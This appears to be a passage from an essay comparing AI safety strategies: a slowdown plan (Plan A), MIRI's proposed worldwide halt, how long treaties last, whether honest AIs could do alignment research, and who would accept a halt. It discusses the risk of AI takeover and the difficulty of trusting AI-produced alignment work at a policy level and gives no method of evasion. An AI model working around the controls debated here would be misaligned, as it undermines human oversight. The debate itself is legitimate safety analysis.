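Small disagreements about an agreement's yearly risk of collapse lead to large differences in how long people expect it to last. At 5% a year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving for ten years but only a 21% chance of surviving for thirty. At 1% a year, the figures would be 90% and 74%. Someone who believes the risk is 5% should want results within a decade, while someone who believes it is 1% can wait longer. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades. The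 Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years, although North Korea left it. A supporter of Plan A said that agreements of this kind often broke down in war games, but that result depends on what the players believed about governments.

There is even less evidence on whether AIs can do trustworthy alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks a billion honest AIs that think a hundred times faster than people might do enough of this research in a few years, but he doubts that humans alone could do enough in a decade. One *AI 2040* author conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs wise enough about philosophical questions to take over the work, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. Kokotajlo's greatest fear about his own plan is that regulators would approve something dangerous. He said anyone who is really afraid of this should choose Plan S.

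MIRI's leaders would use the extra time from a halt to make humans smarter. A commenter who argued for this thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence within about 30 years was almost impossible, and that smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

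### Who would accept a halt if governments offered one?

Belrose would have refused a worldwide halt even if governments could have enforced it. Kokotajlo might have accepted one, since he told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable. Much of his disagreement with MIRI therefore rests on a forecast about politics. Mowshowitz did not endorse Plan A, but he replied to people who found it too fast that slower would be better if possible.

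For people like these, a halt and a slowdown begin the same way. One advocate of a shutdown argued that governments that had carried out all of Plan A would be only two or three steps from stopping completely, so nobody could consistently call Plan A realistic and a shutdown hopeless. A supporter of Plan A accepted that the difference in political difficulty was not obvious, but objected more strongly that MIRI's treaty would slow ordinary safety research during the extra years it provided.

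People who think a halt is right but unlikely still have to decide what to work on. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt said that the AI Futures Project's plan probably would not happen but was worth pushing for, partly because an incomplete version would still help. A donor writing in 2025 put the chance of doom at around 50% and expected pause campaigns, milder regulation and alignment research each to fail. The donor's first choice was still a group that campaigns for a pause, because every other plan looked worse.
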